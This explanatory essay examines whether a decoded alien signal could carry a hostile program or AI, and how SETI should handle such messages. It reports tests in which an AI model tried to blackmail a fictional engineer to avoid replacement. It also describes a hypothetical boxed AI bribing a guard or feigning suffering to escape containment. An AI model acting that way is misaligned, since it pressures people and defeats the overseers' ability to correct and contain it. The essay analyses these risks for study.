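Researchers would probably have to run alien code to find out what a complex message contained, before they could decide whether to trust it. The senders would want to compress a large message to save time, and the receivers would have to follow the senders' method for unpacking it. That method is a program, with perhaps billions of steps, far too many to work through by hand. Even typesetting can involve running code. TeX, which scientists commonly use to write equations, turns typed commands into printed symbols and is also a full programming language.

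Inspecting the code before running it would help, but would not be enough. Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, rules out any general method for telling what every possible program will do. People can still prove that particular programs are safe, especially programs written to make such proofs easy, but a hostile sender would have no reason to write one that way.

Hippke and Learned doubt that the usual precaution, running an alien program on an isolated computer, could contain it indefinitely, because people would have to communicate with the program to learn anything from it. They conclude that anyone who will accept no risk must destroy any complex message. They also think that humanity should send plain text, simple images and music rather than code, because aliens could read these without an advanced computer.

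Their references include Carrigan's papers and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but not *A for Andromeda*. *Pluribus and the Alien Trojan Horse* (Cooper and Ejaz, 2026) connects the two, presenting the serial as science fiction's first case of people downloading an alien artificial intelligence. It summarises the story accurately, including Andromeda's position as the computer's slave, but it too leaves out the sequel. Centauri Dreams' *Distinguishing Between Biological and Machine Civilization Techno-signatures* (2020) does mention the sequel, *The Andromeda Breakthrough*, for its hint that the senders might be machines.

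Hippke and Learned consider the risk from an alien message very small and the possible benefit very large, and they "strongly encourage" people to read any message that arrives. Universe Today reported instead that they want researchers to vet or decontaminate signals, although the paper's title calls decontamination impossible.

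## The case that the danger is small, and where the two sides disagree

Most people who search for alien signals dismiss the danger, as Turchin concedes, though few call it impossible. The astronomer Michael Garrett, who led the drafting of the field's rules for handling a detection, told Cooper and Ejaz in January 2026 that "the concern is legitimate", but they report that he agrees with most of his colleagues that listening is not dangerous. They compare it to crossing a road, which people do every day despite a small risk from reckless drivers. The comparison is a little too comforting, because people know from experience how often road accidents happen, and no road accident could kill everyone.

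Garrett emphasizes that only a signal that carries information could be a malicious message. A steady tone would show that somebody had built a transmitter, but it would carry nothing that could hurt anyone.

### Peaceful aliens and *Contact*

The astronomer Carl Sagan gave the best-known reason for optimism. According to Gizmodo's *Is SETI at risk of downloading a malicious virus from outer space?*, he believed that aggressive civilizations would destroy themselves before they became advanced, leaving only friendly ones to send messages. The Space Review's *Stranger danger* adds that he expected people to gain immensely from such messages with relatively little cultural shock, although decoding them might take decades or centuries. The physicist Jonathan Jiang and his colleagues reasoned similarly when they proposed a new message to the stars. Nautilus' *We Better Think Twice About What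 We Say to ET* reports that they thought long-lived technological species had probably learned to cooperate, or they would not have survived.

Sagan's novel *Contact* (1985) nearly reverses *A for Andromeda*. Astronomers receive plans for a machine whose purpose nobody knows. Some people fear that it is a weapon, but humans build it anyway. It carries a small crew across the galaxy to meet the senders, then brings the crew home. Turchin notes that the characters discuss the risk and decide that aliens who wanted to destroy life on Earth would have simpler ways to do it.

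Seth Shostak, an astronomer at the SETI Institute, makes a related point in *Scientists say space aliens could hack our planet* (2018). He finds it hard to think of anything humans could do for advanced aliens that the aliens could not do more easily themselves. He compares an alien threat to modern humans threatening Neanderthals with nuclear war unless they washed our cars. But this assumes that the aliens can get here. Turchin's senders are too far away to arrive quickly, and they want the Earth to provide another transmitter.

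The science fiction writer David Brin, in *The Dangers of First Contact*, questions whether altruism is common among advanced civilizations, and suggests that SETI's supporters assume it because of their own Western liberal values. Sagan's argument shows at most that surviving civilizations are peaceful among themselves. They could still be hostile to others, as in Turchin's example of a fox, whose cells cooperate while the fox hunts mice. Sagan's argument also describes the typical civilization, whereas Turchin's selection argument needs only one hostile exception. Nobody can settle the matter without evidence about other civilizations, and humanity has not lasted long enough to count as a long-lived one.

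### Can a sender attack machines it has never seen?

Andrew Siemion, then a doctoral student in astronomy at Berkeley, told Gizmodo that detecting a signal is far easier than decoding it, and that his group's searches did not try to decode anything. Shostak adds that SETI receivers average incoming signals over seconds or minutes, which would turn any message into "digital goo". A search that works this way is very unlikely to run an alien program by accident.

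Siemion allowed for one exception. His group's software did not check incoming data as strictly as a security-conscious programmer would check data from the internet. A sender who knew the software in detail might design a signal that overflowed a memory buffer, the space a program reserves for data, and the computer might then execute some of the excess as instructions. But he pointed out that such a sender would do better to attack satellite ground stations or the billions of mobile phones that are always listening for a signal.

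Aliens also seem unlikely to know so much about our software. Shostak calculated in 2018 that senders more than 40 light-years away could not know that people had personal computers, and that those more than 80 light-years away could not know about computers at all. The astronomer Milan Ćirković told Gizmodo that a virus works better the more specialised it is, so one designed for unknown machines would be weak. He still recommended disconnecting SETI equipment from other networks, although he admitted that this would be difficult.

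These objections are strong against Carrigan's early fear of a virus that infects computers directly, but weak against a message that people decode on purpose, because those people supply the knowledge that the senders lack. The senders don't need to know anything about Windows if somebody on Earth will write software to imitate the computer they describe. Turchin mentions CosmicOS, a four-symbol language that people designed for messages to aliens, who are supposed to understand it by running it as a program. Averaging the signal would also give only brief protection, since astronomers who had found one would soon switch to equipment that preserved its content.

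A better objection is that the aliens might fail to make themselves understood. In *Geopolitical Implications of a Successful SETI Program*, Wright, Haramia and Swiney (2022) observe that even other humans would struggle to understand the message astronomers sent from the Arecibo telescope in 1974, and that nobody has translated what dolphins say.

*A Sign in Space*, a simulation of first contact, gives some evidence of how hard an alien message would be to decode. Its organisers transmitted an invented message and invited the public to decode it. Garrett (2026) recounts in *Beyond the Beacon* that a community of thousands extracted the message within days, then kept working for another year before decoding the image in it, a diagram of amino acids. A similar exercise using a program instead of an image would show whether strangers can get from raw data to working code. If they failed with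 a message written by other humans, Turchin's scenario would look much less likely. Success would prove less, because the senders and solvers would have so much in common.

### Would anyone run the program?

Siemion doubted that humanity would ever blindly follow blueprints from another civilization. He expected people to learn to trust alien technology slowly, perhaps over many thousands of years. This is a reasonable guess about humanity as a whole, but a single government may make the decision alone, as one does in secret at Thorness. Even in *Contact*, the optimists' own story, people build a machine without knowing what it is for.

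If the program needed as much computing power as modern AI does, most of the curious individuals who worry Turchin could not run it properly. Garrett is more concerned about the organisations that could. Large companies have the computers, AI systems and signal-processing skills to decode a message, and some have networks of ground stations to receive it. They have no duty to tell anyone what they find. A fragment of the message about energy, materials or computation might seem extraordinarily valuable to them, and a race to use it would reward speed over care.

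Garrett also describes a danger that exists even if the aliens aren't hostile. AI systems trained on human language and images might assign familiar meanings to an alien signal, and people might then act on a translation that is fluent and consistent but wrong.

A cautious group might run the program only on an isolated computer. Cooper and Ejaz develop Hippke and Learned's example of an AI held on the Moon with a single communication channel. The AI might offer cures for diseases in return for more processing power or a wider channel. It might offer a guard whose child was dying of cancer a cure in exchange for its freedom, or tell the public that it was suffering and wait for protesters to demand its release. Garrett told them that researchers might be able to study a download in quarantine, but some risk of outside connections would probably remain.

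Siemion's prediction holds only if every organisation able to receive the message and run the program shows restraint. The organisers of another exercise could easily test this by including a harmless program and counting how many people ran it, although participants who knew it was an exercise would probably be less careful.

### Would the aliens arrive soon after their signals?

The economist Robin Hanson and his colleagues have proposed that some civilizations expand through space at a large fraction of the speed of light, taking over everything they reach. If these aliens travel almost as fast as their signals, few other civilizations will hear from them before the aliens arrive, so a malicious message will gain them little. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, worked through the geometry of this argument in 2022.

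Suppose that a civilization begins transmitting and expanding in every direction at the same moment. After a time *t*, its signals fill a sphere of radius *ct*, where *c* is the speed of light, and its settlements fill a smaller sphere of radius *vt*, where *v* is the speed of expansion. The volume of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius, so the share of the larger sphere that has received signals but not settlers is

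1 − (*v* ÷ *c*)³.

At 90 per cent of the speed of light, this is 1 − 0.729, or 27.1 per cent. (Barnett prints 28.1 per cent, a subtraction error.) The last column of the table shows how long settlers would take to follow the first signal to a planet 100 million light-years away, the typical distance between civilizations in Turchin's main scenario.

| Speed of expansion, as a share of light speed | Share of the volume that hears them first | Delay at 100 million light-years |
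|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87.5% | 100 million years |
| 80% | 48.8% | 25 million years |
| 90% | 27.1% | 11 million years |
| 99% | 3.0% | 1 million years |

Turchin accepts that travel at nearly the speed of light would make a SETI-attack useless, and his scenario assumes speeds of 10 to 50 per cent of light speed. Barnett cites calculations by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg that fusion rockets could reach 80 per cent, and that probes launched by coilguns, a kind of electromagnetic cannon, could reach 99 per cent. But he also quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks nobody knows enough physics to be more than 90 per cent confident that expansion would exceed 90 per cent of light speed.

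Fast expansion makes it unlikely that a planet will be in the gap between the signals and the settlers, but the gap can still be long for anyone living there. Even if the settlers travelled at 99 per cent of light speed, people 100 million light-years away would have about a million years to receive a message and act on it.

A second argument for safety is that expanding aliens should be easy to see. In Hanson's model, the regions they settle should look larger in our sky than the full moon, and astronomers have found no such regions. Barnett agrees that this is strong evidence against having such neighbours, unless their settlements look only slightly different from untouched space. He also thinks a civilization of that size could make itself obvious to anyone if it tried, so the silence suggests that no such senders are nearby or they are not trying very hard.

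Barnett considers one way around this, which is that a hostile sender might prefer a message that only a more advanced civilization could detect. In 1932, when Karl Jansky analysed the first radio signals from space, no computer could have run an alien AI, so people would have had decades to study a message before they could do anything dangerous with it. Barnett admits that this explanation strains credulity. It is also weak because it treats a lack of evidence as part of the sender's plan.

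He is about 99 per cent confident that at least one of the reassuring arguments makes the risk minimal. If they all fail, he puts the chance that SETI directly causes human extinction in the next thousand years at 10 to 20 per cent. Multiplying this by the 1 per cent chance that they all fail gives his overall estimate of 0.1 to 0.2 per cent.

Barnett calls this estimate highly non-robust. For example, with 90 per cent confidence in the reassuring arguments, the risk would be 1 to 2 per cent, but with 99.9 per cent confidence it would be a hundred times smaller. Better knowledge of space travel or wider surveys for alien structures could improve the first judgment, but it is hard to think of any observation, short of receiving a message, that would improve the second much.

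### Is AI built on Earth the nearer risk?

Barnett himself ranks AI above SETI as a threat to human survival. Cooper and Ejaz ask why anyone should worry about a hypothetical alien AI when human-built AI is more real and immediate. They cite tests in which Claude Opus 4, an AI model made by Anthropic, tried to blackmail a fictional engineer to avoid being replaced.

This argument is persuasive as advice about where to spend most of the effort, because human-built AI already exists and nobody has received an alien message. But it gives no reason to think an alien program would be safe, and writing a few rules for handling one would take little time away from other work.

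Turchin connects the two risks because a powerful AI built on Earth could screen messages much as antivirus software screens files. He would therefore rather postpone SETI until people have built one, perhaps within a few decades. The physicist Alexander Panov told him that a postponement would not work and that a single international program could enforce strict rules more easily. Turchin concedes that an AI built on Earth might fall victim to an alien one that had been developing for millions of years longer.

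### Publish the message or keep it secret?

If SETI continues, Turchin proposes that only the discoverers and a small group of trustees should know exactly where a signal came from. They would not publish the full message, share it with other institutions or store it on an internet-connected computer. He fears that if the location and frequency became known, private individuals might record a strong signal with dishes only one to three metres across.

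The International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles* (2026), which Garrett helped to draft, favours openness instead. Discoverers who have confirmed a signal should promptly inform the public, other scientists and the Secretary-General of the United Nations, and should publish the underlying data and "any detected information content".

| | Turchin's proposed rules | The 2026 Declaration |
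|---|---|---|
| Location of the source | Known only to the discoverers and a few trustees | Shared with other observatories so that they can check the signal |
| Content of the message | Not published in full | Published in the discoverers' report |
| Programs and blueprints in the message | Nobody runs or builds them | No rule |
| Radio frequency | Jammed by satellite if the message is dangerous | Protected from interference |

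The Declaration tells researchers not to reply until international consultations have taken place, but it has no rule about running a program received in a message. A reply would take years to reach even the nearest star, while somebody could run a program on the day they decoded it. Garrett told Cooper and Ejaz that the instructions for storing data safely would indirectly reduce the risk. That is doubtful, because secure archives keep a message from being lost or altered but do little to protect the people who open it.

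The main argument for openness is that secrecy could start a conflict between states. In 2020 Kenneth Wisian and John Traphagan argued that governments might fight to monopolize communication with aliens, and that radio observatories should adopt security measures like those at nuclear power plants. Wright and colleagues reply that a monopoly is unlikely. Once astronomers know a signal's location and frequency, others could probably build a receiver for between tens of thousands and a few million dollars. A conversation would also be slow, because an exchange with even the nearest star, four light-years away, would take at least eight years.

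Wright and colleagues also doubt that alien knowledge would give one country a sudden advantage. Medieval scholars could have done nothing with a textbook on nuclear weapons, because they lacked the physics and engineering to use it. But rival governments might conclude from armed guards and closed archives that an observatory had found something important, even if it had found nothing. Wright and colleagues accept that a mistaken belief in a monopoly could cause a conflict, and they think publishing the data would be the best way to correct that belief.

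However, they allow for possible exceptions in fields where people already know enough to use the aliens' help, and one of their examples is advanced AI, which is what Turchin fears a message would contain. Their point about cheap receivers also supports the other side, because if no government can keep a message to itself, no government can stop others from running the program in it.

Garrett adds that states and companies could compete even if none had a monopoly on the signal. They might all have the same recording and race to decode and use it first. Openness would not end that race, but it would let outside scientists check the competitors' claims. Garrett acknowledges that nobody can take back a published message, and that its dangers may be unclear when the discoverers have to decide whether to publish. He still concludes that secrecy is riskier than disclosure.

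Secrecy is also hard to maintain. Cooper (2026), in *How should we handle alien detection in a world of AI*, quotes two examples from Garrett. News of the first gravitational-wave detection leaked before publication, and BLC-1, a candidate alien signal that turned out to be interference, appeared in *The Guardian* before it appeared in a scientific journal. In Hoyle and Elliot's story, secrecy keeps independent scientists away from the machine, but Intel still gets the plans.

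Secrecy would be harder still if astronomers at first took the signal for a simple tone and found the information in it only later, with better equipment. By then, observatories around the world would have recorded it or would know how to. Turchin's plan could work for a while if only the largest telescopes could pick up the content, which Wright and colleagues consider possible but unlikely. So the strength of the actual signal would settle much of the dispute.

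SETI researchers could adopt Turchin's rule against running received programs and still publish everything. Like the rest of the Declaration, the rule would have no legal force, so it would not bind companies or governments. Garrett, Denning and colleagues (2025) explain in *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* that they chose not to ask institutions to sign the Declaration, and treat it as the shared responsibility of the research community. They plan to supplement it with best-practice guidelines, which could include a rule about alien programs. Garrett has already listed hazards that such guidance should consider, including running instructions that nobody understands.
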